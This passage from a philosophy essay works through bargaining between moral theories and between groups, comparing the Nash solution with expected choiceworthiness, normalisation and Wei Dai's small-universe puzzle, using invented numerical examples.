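L got nearly everything in the galaxies example because a small share was enough to satisfy C. Suppose a second linear view, M, replaces C and takes its weight of 0.99, while L keeps its 0.01. On M, as on L, each unit of resources is worth as much as the last, but the two views differ on how best to use them. The weights are again invented, and none of the works discussed here compares M with L.

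### Two linear views

Let s be the share of all resources that goes to M's uses. If neither view gives any value to the other's uses, a division is worth s on M and 1 − s on L. With the disagreement point at zero on both views, the Nash solution gives each view a share equal to its weight, as it did with James's two charities, so s is 0.99. L gets 1 per cent of its ideal, compared with 99.9 per cent against C, although its weight and its demand for resources are the same. Once C had its thousandth of the resources, giving more galaxies to L's uses was no loss on C, but on M every galaxy given to L's uses is an equal loss.

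MEC needs a common scale for the two views. Suppose that a universe full of M's uses is worth as much according to M as a universe full of L's uses is according to L. The expected choiceworthiness of giving M's uses a share s is then 0.99 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s), which rises with s, so L's uses get nothing. If L's universe were worth more than 99 times as much as M's, L's uses would get everything. No exchange rate makes a 1 per cent share for L the uniquely best choice.

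L's share under MEC also depends on whether its rivals agree with each other. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.02 in L and divides the other 0.98 evenly among 98 linear views, each with its own best use for the galaxies. If all the ideals are worth the same, MEC now gives everything to L's uses, because L has more credence than any other single view. The Nash solution gives L's uses 2 per cent whether L has one rival or 98.

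### A use that both views rate highly

A hybrid good can soften the rivalry. Suppose that some use of resources is worth 0.9 of the ideal on both views, and let x be the share that goes to it, with the rest going to M's uses. The value is 1 − 0.1x on M and 0.9x on L, so moving a unit of resources from M's uses to the hybrid costs 0.1 on M and adds 0.9 on L. The Nash formula is:

maximise (1 − 0.1x)^0.99 × (0.9x)^0.01

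The slope of its logarithm is 0.01/x − 0.099/(1 − 0.1x), which is zero when x = 0.1. A tenth of all resources therefore goes to the hybrid and the rest to M's uses. M still gets 99 per cent of its ideal, as it did without the hybrid, but each unit it concedes now brings L nine units instead of one, so L reaches 9 per cent of its ideal.

If L's weight is p and the hybrid is worth h on both views, the share that goes to the hybrid is p/(1 − h), and the results are:

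- on M, 1 − p
- on L, p × h/(1 − h)

This holds while p is below 1 − h and h is at least a half. A hybrid worth less than a half is useless, because both views do better if the resources go to their own uses. If p is between 1 − h and h, all the resources go to the hybrid and both views get h. For the bliss and wisdom groups, p was 0.1 and h was 0.8. The formula gives the wisdom group 40 per cent, which was the most it could get from any deal the bliss group would accept.

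| Value of the hybrid on both views | Share for the hybrid (Nash) | Result on M (Nash) | Result on L (Nash) | Result on L (MEC, ideals worth the same) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hybrid | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 99% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 99% | 9% | 0 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 99% | 49% | 0 |
| 0.995 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

L reaches half of its ideal only if the hybrid is worth more than about 0.98. Under MEC, a unit of the hybrid is worth 0.9 in expectation and a unit of M's uses is worth 0.99, so L gets nothing until the hybrid is worth more than 0.99, at which point everything goes to the hybrid.

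Newberry and Ord argue geometrically that MEC seldom selects compromises. On a graph of each option's value on the two theories, options with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate. MEC chooses the first option that such a line touches as it slides in from the top right. Most slopes touch an extreme option first, but the better the compromise, the wider the range of slopes that select it. With credences of 0.99 in M and 0.01 in L, a hybrid that achieves 0.6 of each theory's ideal wins under MEC if L's ideal is worth between 66 and about 149 times as much as M's. A hybrid that achieves 0.9 of each wins if L's ideal is worth between 11 and 891 times as much.

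When the theories value different resources, the effect is the same as with a hybrid. Suppose the stars provide 90 per cent of all the value on M and the planets 10 per cent, and these shares are reversed on L. For each planet used for L's purposes, M loses a ninth of what L gains. The Nash solution gives L a tenth of the planets and nothing else, so L again reaches 9 per cent of its maximum value while M reaches 99 per cent.

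### Equal say

The results under MEC depend on assuming that M's ideal and L's ideal are worth the same. When nobody knows how two theories' scales compare, normalisation is one systematic way to make such an assumption. It rescales each theory so that some measure of the spread of its values is the same for all of them. Range normalisation equalises the difference in value between the best and worst options. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in 2000. Variance normalisation equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean.

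Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge such methods by a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. They begin with examples that violate it. If someone treats average and total utilitarianism as agreeing about worlds with one inhabitant, the total version determines nearly every decision about population size in a world of billions, much as in Greaves and Ord's cases. If she instead treats them as agreeing about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, the average version determines almost every such decision.

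In their other case, a person is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a one-in-a-million credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both views put the same value on a life, she should refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

Normalisation removes this sort of dominance. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a trillion also multiplies its spread by a trillion, so the rescaling cancels the factor. When the theories' ranges are equal, L's adherents gain nothing by holding that the galaxies are worth a trillion times as much on L as on M. Equal ranges would also let the uses favoured by the satiable view C keep their thousandth under MEC, which they lost when the stakes on L were very high.

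It is harder to say whether cutting a theory down like this is legitimate. A critic can object that theories can't be treated unfairly the way people can, and that if a theory's stakes are high, the calculation should include them at full size. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything about how theories really compare by giving them equal say. They do think equal say has two more modest uses, deliberately limiting the influence of high-stakes theories and supplying a common scale where none exists. Someone who adopts normalisation to limit high-stakes theories has already decided that fanaticism is a mistake, so she can't cite the sensible results as evidence for that view.

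### Range or variance

Range normalisation uses only the best and worst options, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that it therefore gives some theories far too much influence. They imagine a person with a credence of 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Her remaining 0.01 is in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the ranges are equal, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist view were only one in a hundred million.

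On the absolutist view, nearly every option is either permissible or terrible, while on the utilitarian view nearly every option lies in the middle. Suppose that one theory puts 50 of 100 options at 0 and the other 50 at 1, while a second theory puts 98 at 0, one at 1 and one at −1. If we scale the theories to have equal ranges, the distance from worst to best is the same on both. If we scale them to have equal variances instead, that distance is about seven times as long on the second theory, so an ordinary choice on the first no longer counts as much as a rare catastrophe on the second.

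Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments for normalising by variance. The first starts with a theory that rates all options as equally good, and so can't influence any decision. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point on a graph according to the value it gives each option, and the theories that are indifferent between them form a diagonal line. A theory's distance from that line is a natural measure of its influence. On the ordinary geometric definition of distance, theories with the same variance are equally far from the line. But other definitions support range normalisation, or a method that uses distances from the median.

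The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote will change a result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suppose that a person's credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount and that nothing is known about her other credences. They require the expected improvement in her decisions, as measured by that theory, to be the same for every theory. They prove that, under certain assumptions, only variance normalisation meets this requirement. If only the chance of changing the decision counts, and not the size of the improvement, the proof instead supports a method based on the average gap between pairs of options.

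Two arguments that reach the same method from different starting points support it better than one would, although each depends on a particular choice of definition. The choice doesn't help L against M. If every division of the resources counts equally, the values on L are a mirror image of the values on M, with the same range and variance. L's uses get no resources whether the theories are scaled by range or by variance.

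### Which options count

The spread of a theory's values depends on the list of options, so under range normalisation an option that nobody would choose can reverse the result for M and L. Suppose the list also includes an act worth −100 on M and 0 on L. The range on M is now 101, while the range on L is still 1. After rescaling, M's ideal is worth 1/101 as much as L's, and MEC gives every galaxy to L's uses.

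The same thing can happen to Abdullah, who was choosing among grant applications. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the migraine application can also change the verdict of MEC with normalised scales. With equal credences, the verdict switches from the disease project to cash transfers, as in the Nash model, whether the scales are normalised to equal ranges or equal variances. They propose the same remedy, considering only options on the Pareto frontier, which also removes the −100 act.

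Lockhart's method is "narrow", since it rescales the theories afresh for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a "broad" method, which sets the scales once, using every set of options a person might face, weighted by how likely she would have thought each set before she had any evidence. They object that every narrow method allows cycles. With only two options, narrow rescaling makes the gap between them the same on every theory, so the option with more credence behind it wins, and the results across several pairs can form a cycle, as in the moral parliament. They also object that narrow methods prevent some decisions from mattering more than others on a given theory. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow rescaling makes it matter equally to both.

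The broad method is much harder to use, because a person would have to know roughly where an option falls among all the options she could ever have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, saying they describe what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for making it. The limitation is serious for a decision about the galaxies, which would involve nearly all accessible resources and is far outside ordinary experience. The result depends on how much weight such a decision had beforehand among the thousands of small decisions that make up a life.

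### Linear rivals among groups

Normalisation is less promising for groups than for theories. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on the same line of research, notes that under any normalisation of this kind, a party can sometimes gain by lying unless one party dictates the result. This matters little for theories, but groups could exploit it, so they are more likely to bargain over what they own or can take.

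Suppose that M's adherents own 99 per cent of the resources and L's adherents own 1 per cent. Without a deal, M's adherents already get 99 per cent of their ideal, so they would gain nothing from the bargain that starts from zero, in which L gets 9 per cent. Any deal over a hybrid worth 0.9 must give L between 1 and 9 per cent. If both groups' gains over what they own count equally in the Nash formula, L gets 5 per cent and M about 99.4. If each group's share of resources is also used as its exponent in the formula, L gets barely more than the 1 per cent it already had.

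It therefore matters how many rivals a linear view is likely to have. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences, then altruists make up something like 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If N is 1,000, altruists are one person in a thousand overall and about 1 per cent of those with linear preferences. If all altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that about a tenth of the population has them.

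Suppose that everyone has equal power, and that the other nine tenths of the population need only a negligible share and leave the remaining tenth to divide the rest equally. The altruists then get about 1 per cent of the resources, which is ten times their share of the population but no better than L's position against M. If only one person in a hundred had linear preferences, the same altruists would get about 10 per cent. The essay calls the factor of ten rough and gives no data for it. Even 1 per cent may overstate what the correct moral view gets, since the altruists could also disagree about what to build.

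Today few people have values on a cosmic scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. They think this could change in a technologically advanced society for two reasons. Reflection with superintelligent advisers might lead many more people to adopt linear views that don't discount the future. Enormous wealth would also lead people to spend mostly on their linear wants, whether or not those are altruistic.

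Saving could add to the effect. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to save and invest more, and perhaps have more children, so their share of resources should grow over time. Some altruists are like this, but so are patient egoists and patient followers of a mistaken ideology. People might also make the main decisions about the long-term future before these shares have grown much.

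The timing of a bargain matters too. Forethought notes that people whose wants are mostly easy to satisfy might settle now for the goods that satisfy them, but that once they are very rich they would already have those goods, and their remaining preferences would be linear in resources. To see how large the difference could be in the galaxies example, suppose that C's adherents value their first thousandth of all resources at 1 and the whole surplus at 0.01.

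- If the bargain starts from zero, the Nash solution gives L's uses the entire surplus, as before.
- If C's adherents already own their thousandth when the bargaining starts, only the surplus is left to divide, and both groups value it linearly. The Nash solution gives L's uses 1 per cent of it.

C's adherents have the same preferences in both cases, but in the second they bargain just as M's adherents would. L's adherents therefore have a reason to reach a binding agreement early, while the other group still has something it badly wants.

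### A majority with no use for the galaxies

A linear view loses out mainly because it competes with other linear views. Its small weight alone matters much less, since L had the same weight against C and got almost everything. Even a linear rival does little harm if a nearly perfect hybrid is available.

The claim fails, however, if a satiable majority can make laws for everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn of majority bans like those on psychedelic drugs, and point out that voters may have an incentive to show loyalty to a social group rather than weigh reasons. Suppose that C's adherents have their utopia in the Milky Way and no plans for any other galaxy, but vote to ban L's uses everywhere because opposing those uses has become a way to show loyalty to their group. The other galaxies stay empty and L's adherents get nothing, even though no group with a linear view has competed with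 them.

A bargain would not produce this outcome if C's adherents were indifferent to what happens in the other galaxies. Lifting the ban would give L's adherents nearly everything they want without making C's adherents worse off, so the ban is not on the Pareto frontier. Majority voting doesn't rule out such outcomes, and L's adherents still have little to offer in exchange for votes.

If C's adherents object to L's uses on principle, the Nash solution depends on how strongly they object. Suppose they would regard filling all the galaxies with L's uses as a tenth as bad as their own utopia is good. With the disagreement point at zero on both views, the Nash solution allocates about 10 per cent of the resources to L's uses. If they regard it as a hundredth as bad or less, everything outside the utopia can go to L's uses. A ban gives L's uses nothing, however mild the disapproval. So adherents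 of a view that is satiable about its own projects can still compete for every galaxy if they care what other people do there and have the votes to stop them.

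## How much one bargain covers

L's adherents could not lift the ban because the vote covered only that question, and they had nothing to offer in return. If the negotiation had also covered something C's adherents wanted, the two groups might have reached a deal. The range of questions a bargain covers matters just as much for one person divided between moral theories.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two others die. She can also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in a common-sense theory. On total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the common-sense theory, helping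 the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, and killing one is much worse than letting two die.

| What Jenny does | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kills one, funds extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Lets two die, funds extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kills one, funds homeless support | −9 | −9 |
| Lets two die, funds homeless support | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes the decisions one at a time, each is a choice between two options on which the theories disagree. The Nash solution is then a lottery with chances equal to her credences, so she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to kill someone and another to decide where the money goes. The stakes don't affect these chances, even though killing matters far more on one theory and the money far more on the other. The two tosses give each row of the table a one-in-four chance, so the expected value is 0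 on both theories.

If she makes the decisions together, she can choose among all four rows and any lottery over them. The worst outcome on the Pareto frontier is −10 for each theory. Measured from there, the second row is a gain of 19 for both, and no other option or lottery has as high a product of gains. So she lets the two people die and funds the extinction work. The formula gives the same answer for any credence in total utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95.

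Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash model. The most fundamental description of Jenny's situation would include every choice she will ever face, but nobody can work with that. She has to divide her life into manageable decisions, and there is no uniquely correct way to do it. A usable rule should therefore give roughly the same advice for many different ways of dividing it, a requirement they call small-world consistency.

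### Why MEC gives one answer

Under MEC, the value of a combination is the sum of its parts, so Jenny gets the same answer whether she evaluates the two choices separately or together. If the two theories share the scale in the table, killing one person instead of letting two die is 1 better on total utilitarianism and 19 worse on the common-sense theory, so at equal credences it lowers expected choiceworthiness by 9. Funding extinction work raises it by 9.

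This works only if the theories treat the two questions as separable, meaning that the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other. A theory on which a generous gift partly makes up for a killing doesn't meet this condition. The Nash formula links the questions even when every theory treats them as separable, because it takes the logarithm of each theory's total gain. If the donation already produces a large gain according to total utilitarianism, a further small gain from the killing counts for less.

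MEC also needs a scale that stays fixed from one decision to the next. Suppose Jenny has a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism and rescales the theories for each decision so that their ranges are equal. If she makes the two decisions separately, total utilitarianism decides both, so she kills one person and funds extinction-risk work. If she considers them together, the ranges are already equal, and the second row wins by 9 to 2. Structural MEC, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use as their main standard of comparison, therefore avoids the problem only with a broad method of setting the scales.

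### Choices that may never come up

Jenny could try to make her bargain as wide as possible. Plant lists how grand the bargains should be as an open problem for his version of internal bargaining. One difficulty is that a bargain over a whole life covers choices the person may never face, so its results depend on her guesses about the future.

Suppose Jenny has to decide about the killing now, and has only some chance of later having $1 million to give away. The gains from the donation shrink in proportion to that chance. With equal credences, and the worst outcomes on the frontier as the disagreement point, the compromise is still the Nash solution if the chance is above one in 19, or about 5 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the solution is to kill the one person with a probability of about 40 per cent. As the chance approaches zero, the solution returns to the fair coin. A small change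 in her financial prospects can therefore affect whether she kills someone.

A moral parliament also has to settle how many decisions one bargain covers, as Kira's did with her dinners. If it meets separately for each decision, the delegates can't trade a vote today for a vote next year, so the person may follow a plan that is worse on every theory than another she could have followed. If it meets only once, the delegates have to plan for every way her credences might change.

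### Wide bargains among groups

Two groups with the values in Jenny's table would also do better by settling both questions together. If they fight over each question separately, with an even chance of winning each time, each group can expect 0. If the utilitarians give way on killing and the others give way on the money, each group gets 9.

Groups that bargain over several questions together can still reach any deal they could have reached separately, so some package must be at least as good for everyone as the separate settlements. But a bargaining rule that starts from zero may select a different package that leaves a group worse off than two smaller bargains would have. Using the separate settlements as the disagreement point for the wider bargain guards against this. In Jenny's case that point is worth 0 on both theories, and the solution is still the compromise. Groups automatically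 have this safeguard if each can reject the package and settle one question at a time.

Negotiating quickly becomes harder as the number of questions grows. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and the parties would have to compare them by each group's standards. Superintelligent negotiators would reduce this problem.

Wide talks would not remove the incentive to hold out. If a package needs everyone's consent, a single group can block agreement on all the questions at once and demand large concessions in return for signing. Wide talks also let a group threaten damage on a question it cares little about to get its way on another.

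If a package doesn't need everyone's consent, some groups may leave others to provide the goods that all of them value. Forethought therefore warns against highly fragmented government, including libertarian futures in which individuals fully control their own resources and worlds with millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. But a government that could make a million galaxy owners contribute to a shared good could also enforce the ban on L's uses, so the minority has good reason to fear the authority that the broadest bargain may need.

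### Before and after people are rich

A bargain can also be narrow in time. In the example that illustrated the timing effect Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, the early bargain between C's adherents and L's adherents covered C's first thousandth as well as the surplus, while the late one covered only the surplus. The early bargain is slightly worse for C's adherents, who end up with 1 instead of 1.0099.

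They therefore have only a weak reason to delay. If they think waiting brings more than about a 1 per cent risk of losing their utopia altogether, they do better to sign early. L's adherents could also offer them something worth a little more than 0.01 to sign at once.

But once C's adherents were rich, they would want to go back on the deal. Superintelligence might make near-unbreakable contracts possible, though these could come too late for an early bargain. Until then, L's adherents would have to rely on weaker protections.

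People may also want different things by then. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People who bargain before reflecting don't know which views they will end up with. This could make it easier to agree on fair terms, because anyone might turn out to be in the minority. But an early bargain could also bind them to terms that none of them would accept after reflection.

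### Influence in small and vast universes

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) extends the bargain to cover what the universe might have been like. Dai writes that people had until recently thought the universe might support unlimited computation, and so an unlimited number of minds, but by 2014 the best guess was a finite limit of around 10^120 operations.

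Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Before the evidence came in, both thought it equally likely that the universe could support 10^120 operations or at least 3^^^3, a number too large to write out in ordinary notation. They could have agreed that Tom would give Eve everything he owned, $1 million, if the universe turned out to be small, and that Eve would give Tom $100,000 if it turned out to be vast. Tom would accept these seemingly lopsided terms because, by his standards, money could do much more good in a vast universe.

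Most people are neither Tom nor Eve, but a morally uncertain person may have delegates for both views.

1. The delegates can trade influence in one kind of universe for influence in another.
2. At some time in the past, the person thought there was a good chance that the universe was vast.
3. On total utilitarianism, influence is worth far more in a vast universe. On egoism and many other views, the size of the universe makes little difference.
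4. The utilitarian delegates would therefore have given up their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones.
5. Our universe seems to be one of the small ones.
6. The person should act as if the delegates had made that deal.

Dai concludes that delegates who care little about astronomical waste (the loss of future lives that humanity could have created) would now effectively control the parliament.

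### How much the utilitarian delegates would give up

The Nash formula can show how extreme the fourth step is, though Dai doesn't use it and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be small or vast, and a vast one can hold 1,000 times as much. On egoism, control of either is worth the same, while on total utilitarianism control of the vast one is worth 1,000 times as much. Let the disagreement point be zero on both views, and let p be the credence in total utilitarianism.

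Under the solution, total utilitarianism gets a share of 2p in the vast universe and nothing in the small one when p is below a half. It gets part of the small universe only if p is above 1,000/1,001.

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Its share of influence if the universe is small | Its share if the universe is vast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9995 | 50% | 100% |

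Someone 99 per cent sure of total utilitarianism would thus ignore it completely after learning that she lived in a small universe. The enormous stakes that give a linear view so much power under MEC would remove its influence over the only universe she can affect. Anyone suspicious of fanaticism about unlikely facts has the same reason to be suspicious of this trade, because the utilitarian delegates give up the small universe by multiplying a probability by an enormous payoff. They would have far less reason to do so if there were a limit on how good an outcome could be.

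The trade also requires two views that compete for the same resources. Tom and Eve both had uses for Tom's $1 million. In the galaxies example, C needs only a thousandth of even the small universe, so C's delegates have no use for the rest and L's delegates have no reason to give it up. Dai's argument therefore weakens a linear view's claim on a person's present money and time more than its claim on distant galaxies.

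### Objections to the deal

Several people who commented on the post objected to the first step of the deal. One argued that delegates should not redistribute influence unconditionally, because what the person later discovers ought to affect her choices. But the transfer between Tom and Eve is conditional, because each side gets its money only after a discovery. Another pointed out that one person may be unable to keep both halves of the bargain. If the universe turned out to be vast, her egoist side would owe enormous sacrifices, and someone who gave up nearly all comfort might do worse work for years. This limits what the egoist delegates can credibly offer, which would make the trade smaller but not pointless.

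Dai defends trading by arguing that without it, a person will sometimes choose an option that is worse than another on every theory she finds plausible. He admits that the conclusion made him more sceptical of the moral parliament, but thinks that any other method that allows trades will lead to the same conclusion.

The second step depends on the person's history. If someone first thought about moral uncertainty after reading the newer cosmology, her delegates never had a chance to make the bet. If the deal depends on what a person actually believed, she and an older friend with exactly the same beliefs today should now act differently, which is hard to accept. If it depends on what she ought to have believed before she had any evidence, someone has to specify those beliefs.

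Commenters also disputed the fifth step. One thought that the universe was almost certainly infinite, and another replied that expansion has put about 92 per cent of the observable universe permanently out of reach, even at the speed of light. The argument doesn't require certain evidence, but it does depend on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose that observations are right 90 per cent of the time about whether the universe is small or vast. One in ten vast universes would then look small, so influence in a universe that looks small would still be worth about a ninth as much to the utilitarian delegates as influence in one that looks vast. They would keep some influence in universes that look small if the credence in total utilitarianism was above 0.9.

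The sixth step is the most contentious. Tom owes Eve nothing if they never met, and the delegates never met either. One reason to honour the deal anyway is updateless decision theory, the idea that one should follow the plan that would have looked best before learning what one now knows. One participant in the discussion knew of no specific argument against applying the idea here, but thought that it might be wrong in general and that nobody knew how to apply its mathematics to people.

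Dai raised the puzzle again in 2022, in response to Plant's report on internal bargaining. One respondent agreed that the obvious form of internal bargaining would leave a person under the "dead hand" of her old evidence, and proposed that she honour only the contracts the representatives would have made in the past if they had had her present evidence. Representatives who knew that the universe was small would have had no reason to bet on a vast one, so the utilitarian side would keep its influence. Lloyd treats changed credences the same way.

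That rule protects the utilitarian side but makes every other bet about the facts unenforceable. Suppose two representatives agree that one will control spending on flood defences if the flood risk proves high, and the other will control it if the risk proves low. Both might expect to gain a great deal from this deal, but once the risk is known, the losing side can cancel by pointing out that it would never have signed if it had known. The representatives can still trade resources whose value they already know.

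If a donor who splits her money between present needs and the distant future learns that the future can hold less than she had hoped, she might simply move some of the money to present needs, without any contract. Dai's conclusion goes much further, because under his deal the utilitarian delegates lose their votes even if the best project for the distant future is still excellent by ordinary standards.

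### Dai's follow-up and the reaction

Dai (2018) returned to the subject in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. He accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument about the deal, though he doesn't say why, and looks for other ways in which much larger universes could matter. For example, our universe might be a simulation running inside a far richer one, and people might be able to leave it or make decisions that affect what happens outside. In the 2014 argument, the vast universe was a possibility that seemed to have turned out false, whereas here it may exist alongside ours.

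Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He asks only that people make sure they, and any advanced AI that helps them, become good enough at philosophy to judge such a possibility correctly later. He doesn't ask anyone to act on it now. One reviewer of the post agreed that nobody with a present-day human brain should try to influence other universes.

The 2014 puzzle has received little attention from academic philosophers. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019), richard_ngo asked forum readers for sources. Dai replied that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper did not address the puzzle. He called the puzzle "a central open problem" for the moral parliament and said that a version of it applies to MEC as well. Another reader suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that none cares more than the others about the near future.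 But even with the same discount rate, Tom and Eve would still disagree about the value of a vast universe, because Eve cares only about herself.

### Agreements between worldviews

Donors use similar reasoning about hypothetical agreements to divide their money. When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was working out how much of its capital each worldview should control, it asked whether to treat worldviews as agents with different goals who can trade and make agreements, or as different beliefs about the facts, to which it could assign probabilities. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2018) lists "fairness agreements" between worldviews among the things that could affect the division, along with the credence in each worldview and the total value at stake.

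The organisation's earlier case for diversification gives one basis for such an agreement. In it, people with different values choose common principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position each will occupy. The organisation argues that they would probably agree that anyone who ends up with outsized resources should spread them over several worldviews.

In an invented example, supporters of global health and supporters of animal welfare each have an even chance of gaining control of $100 million, and each side values spending on its own cause at the square root of the amount in millions. If the winner keeps everything, each side has an even chance of a value of 10, or 5 on average. If they agree beforehand that the winner will share the money equally, each side is certain to get about 7.1. With constant returns, both arrangements would have the same average value, so the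 agreement would have no advantage for people who care only about the average. The case for a fairness agreement therefore depends on diminishing returns or a dislike of risk.

The winner's reason to honour an agreement that nobody made is the one given in the sixth step of Dai's argument. Someone who rejects that step can still share the money out of fairness, but would then be using the bargain only to work out what is fair.

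A forum post called *Moral trade impact distributions and large worlds* applies the veil of ignorance to how important one person will become. The person has some credence in a theory of moral constraints, such as rules against lying, and some in an aggregative theory like utilitarianism. On the theory of constraints, what one person can do is naturally limited, while on the aggregative theory, a few people matter enormously more than the rest. Before they know how influential she will be, representatives of the two theories might agree to let the constraints guide her if she turns out to be typical and the aggregative theory guide her if she becomes an important leader.

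The calculation is the same as for the two universes. If one person in 1,000 becomes a leader and a leader's effect is a million times larger, the aggregative theory gets no influence over a typical person unless credence in it is above about 0.999. But the people with the most power would then be free of the rules against lying and killing. A leader can also break those rules on a much larger scale than anyone else, so the theory of constraints probably has more at stake in her life than in other lives.

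### Cooperation through correlated decisions

Some agreements might work between real parties who can never communicate. Caspar Oesterheld has argued that a large enough universe probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do but have different values. Each agent's decision about whether to take the others' values into account is evidence about what the others decide, although it has no effect on them.

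Suppose that two distant civilisations each control one unit of resources. Each can use its unit for its own ideal, which is worth 1 to itself and nothing to the other, or for a hybrid good worth 0.8 to both. If both choose the hybrid, each gets 1.6 instead of 1. If each expects that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability r, the expected values are:

- for choosing the hybrid, 0.8 + 0.8 × r
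- for choosing its own ideal, 1 + 0.8 × (1 − r)

The hybrid is better when r is above 0.625. Someone who counts only what her choice causes will disagree, because switching to the hybrid lowers her payoff by 0.2 whatever the other civilisation does. So the case for cooperating depends entirely on whether a choice can be worth making because of what it indicates about other people's choices.

Sceptics can also doubt that r is high. Two civilisations that both build telescopes and do arithmetic may not think alike about cooperation, and an agent who has read about the idea and is deciding whether to exploit it may resemble very few others.

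Cooperation of this kind could also change how much the size of our own universe matters. In *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, a discussion of how many happy lives the accessible universe could hold, one reader argues that because of such cooperation and related kinds of trade, that number has little bearing on how much a person should care about the long-term future. In the same discussion, Dai refers to his 2014 post and says he often responds to bad news by thinking that at least we are not in a much bigger or richer universe.

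Even agents who accept the reasoning need to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Johannes Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem in which the parties are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances, and he suggests that the Nash solution might be a natural choice. But to calculate it, each agent has to estimate how common various values are in places it will never observe, and what the others would do if nobody cooperated. If two agents make different assumptions about what would happen without cooperation, they will aim at different compromises, and neither can find out.

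## Credence is not power

When bargaining between moral theories is compared with compromise between groups, a theory's credence takes the place of a group's power. But credence is supposed to follow the evidence, while a group can be powerful whatever the evidence for its values. An agent could also estimate exactly how common various values are, whether in places it will never observe or among groups that live side by side, and still not know which are correct.

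Suppose someone has studied the arguments carefully and is 90 per cent sure of the linear view L. Its adherents own 1 per cent of all resources, and adherents of the rival linear view M own the rest. If she handles her own uncertainty by having the two views bargain, starting from zero, the Nash solution gives L's uses 90 per cent. If the two groups bargain instead and neither values the other's uses, L's uses get only the 1 per cent that L's adherents already own, whatever her reasons for believing L.

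### How groups come to have power

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, consider how people might allocate star systems beyond our own. If anyone can claim what they reach first, the tiny number of people most willing and able to grab resources may end up in control. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many resources may go to people who have no use for them or would do harm with them. In a note, they add that they see no reason why people with the correct moral view would be more likely to win a contest of force.

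In a bargain between groups, beings that can't advocate for themselves get only what someone with power wants for them. Some groups have gained power partly by winning arguments, and Forethought credits much of the progress against discrimination to groups that advocated for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't advocate for themselves in these ways. Neither could digital minds designed never to complain. By contrast, a morally uncertain person can give credence to a theory on which chickens matter even if nobody else speaks up for them.

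Power can also change what people believe. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The number of people who hold a view therefore depends partly on past pressure.

### Other people's beliefs as evidence

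The number of people who believe a moral theory can still be evidence about whether it is true. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, use this idea to connect one person's uncertainty with disagreement in a society. They ask whether moral uncertainty supports the public justification principle, under which a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person.

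Barrett and Schmidt find the beginnings of an argument in the work of the political philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Gaus. Suppose that, for every possible law, at least one reasonable person judges correctly whether it is justified. Then a government that never enforces a law that a reasonable person rejects will never enforce an unjustified one. Barrett and Schmidt object that this government will also fail to enforce many justified laws, and that the argument leaves out how much is at stake in either kind of mistake.

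Barrett and Schmidt add several considerations to make up for this. Some theories count coercion as wrong in itself, but no plausible theory counts a failure to coerce as wrong in itself. Imposing a law on people who reject it may also be disrespectful or damage trust. The case is strongest if the standard of justification is low, so that a law passes when everyone finds it acceptable, even if nobody thinks it is best. They illustrate this with laws that two reasonable people rate as disastrous, OK or great. The numbers here are invented to match those ratings.

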